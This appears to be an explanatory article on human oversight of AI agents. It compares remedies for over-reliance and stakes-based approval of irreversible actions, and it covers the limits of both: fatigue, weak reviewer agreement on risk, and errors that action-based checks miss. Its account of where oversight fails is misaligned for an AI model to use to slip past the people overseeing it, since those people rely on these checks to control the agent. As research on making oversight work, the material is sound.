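| Remedy | Example |
|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | Users record their own view before they see the agent's |
| Better choice of decisions | Users review related actions together, and software checks whatever needs no judgement |
| Monitoring of the overseer | The organisation plants known errors and counts how many the reviewer catches |
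| Training | Users regularly do the task without AI |
| Workload | Reviewers take breaks, rotate and share long jobs |
| Role design | Nobody approves work whose approval benefits them |

Some of these remedies have been used in other settings. Earlier experiments with one-shot AI advice found that making people think first can reduce over-reliance, though people may like such systems less. Airport security inserts images of fictional threats into baggage scans to test its staff. Mitchell and colleagues haven't tested their remedies on people who oversee agents. They also acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance that an employer could misuse.

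Planted errors might also keep people alert for only a short time. In the programming study, some tasks had an obvious defect that made the supplied tests fail. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

Mitchell and colleagues also respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns pages for the user to judge, they argue, while an agent takes actions that the user is supposed to authorise, which requires keeping track of a plan as it unfolds. They agree that displays are necessary, but argue that better ones won't solve the problem because they can't cure tiredness or make up for missing expertise. In the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a carefully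 designed display raised users' confidence without helping them catch more errors, which supports this argument.

### Saving attention for actions that matter

A more optimistic view is that oversight changes form as automation increases. People who no longer approve every step can review a plan, watch for signs of trouble and decide whether to allow the few actions that could do serious harm. Experienced Claude Code users seem to be moving this way, since they approve fewer actions individually but interrupt more often.

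*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes oversight that depends on the stakes. For low-risk browsing, a log and a later check may be enough. Payments, deletions and changes to permissions generally need a preview or explicit approval. The agent should also prefer reversible actions, such as saving a draft instead of sending an email, or moving a file to the recycle bin instead of erasing it.

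Companies and governments have adopted similar ideas. OpenAI's Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks. Singapore's framework for AI agents lists four occasions for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user. Some proposals would relax the requirements once an agent has proved reliable.

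Reviewing only an agent's irreversible actions could save a lot of time. Suppose an agent takes 300 actions, five of them irreversible, and each request takes 30 seconds to read carefully. Reviewing all of them would take two and a half hours, and reviewing the five would take two and a half minutes. Mitchell and colleagues agree with much of this approach, because they also want to reserve people's attention for decisions that need judgement. But they doubt that people will still be able to make those decisions well after months of leaving the rest to the agent.

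The approach works only if someone identifies the important actions in advance. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) found only moderate agreement among reviewers on which of 125 agent actions were risky (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). An agent that uses a single threshold for everyone will therefore ask some users too often and others not often enough.

Grading actions also does little to catch errors in information. When the agent guessed the youth ticket price, it only read web pages and wrote an answer, so it took no risky or irreversible action. The harm would come later, if the family bought the wrong passes. A system that asks for approval only before consequential actions would miss this error, so someone would still have to check the answer.

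The approach also assumes that people decide more carefully when they decide less often. Yan's experiment, the most direct test so far, found no improvement, but the session was too short to show whether fewer requests prevent fatigue over a working day.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that if an agent asks the user only after taking an irreversible action, it notifies them but gives them no control. It also concludes that existing systems don't establish how often a person should be involved, especially when one person supervises many agents at once.

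A well-timed request for approval is of little use to someone who can't judge it. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) studied how scientists oversee agents. According to a summary from the Social Science Research Council, they identified four requirements through fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory: knowing what the system can and can't do, seeing enough of its actions, being able to control it, and stepping in before a small error grows. An approval prompt mainly provides control, and the person must already know what the system can and can't do. Someone who makes only five decisions a day may have more energy for each but know less about the work that led to it.

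Dhanorkar and colleagues note that research on human oversight consists mostly of arguments and short experiments with artificial tasks. A better test of these two views would run for months in a real workplace. Some teams would approve every action, some would approve only the consequential ones, and some would check the finished work. Researchers would plant harmless errors throughout and test how well everyone works without AI at the start and the end. If Mitchell and colleagues are right, the teams that make fewer decisions would gradually catch fewer errors and do worse without AI. If attention is the main problem, those teams should catch more errors.
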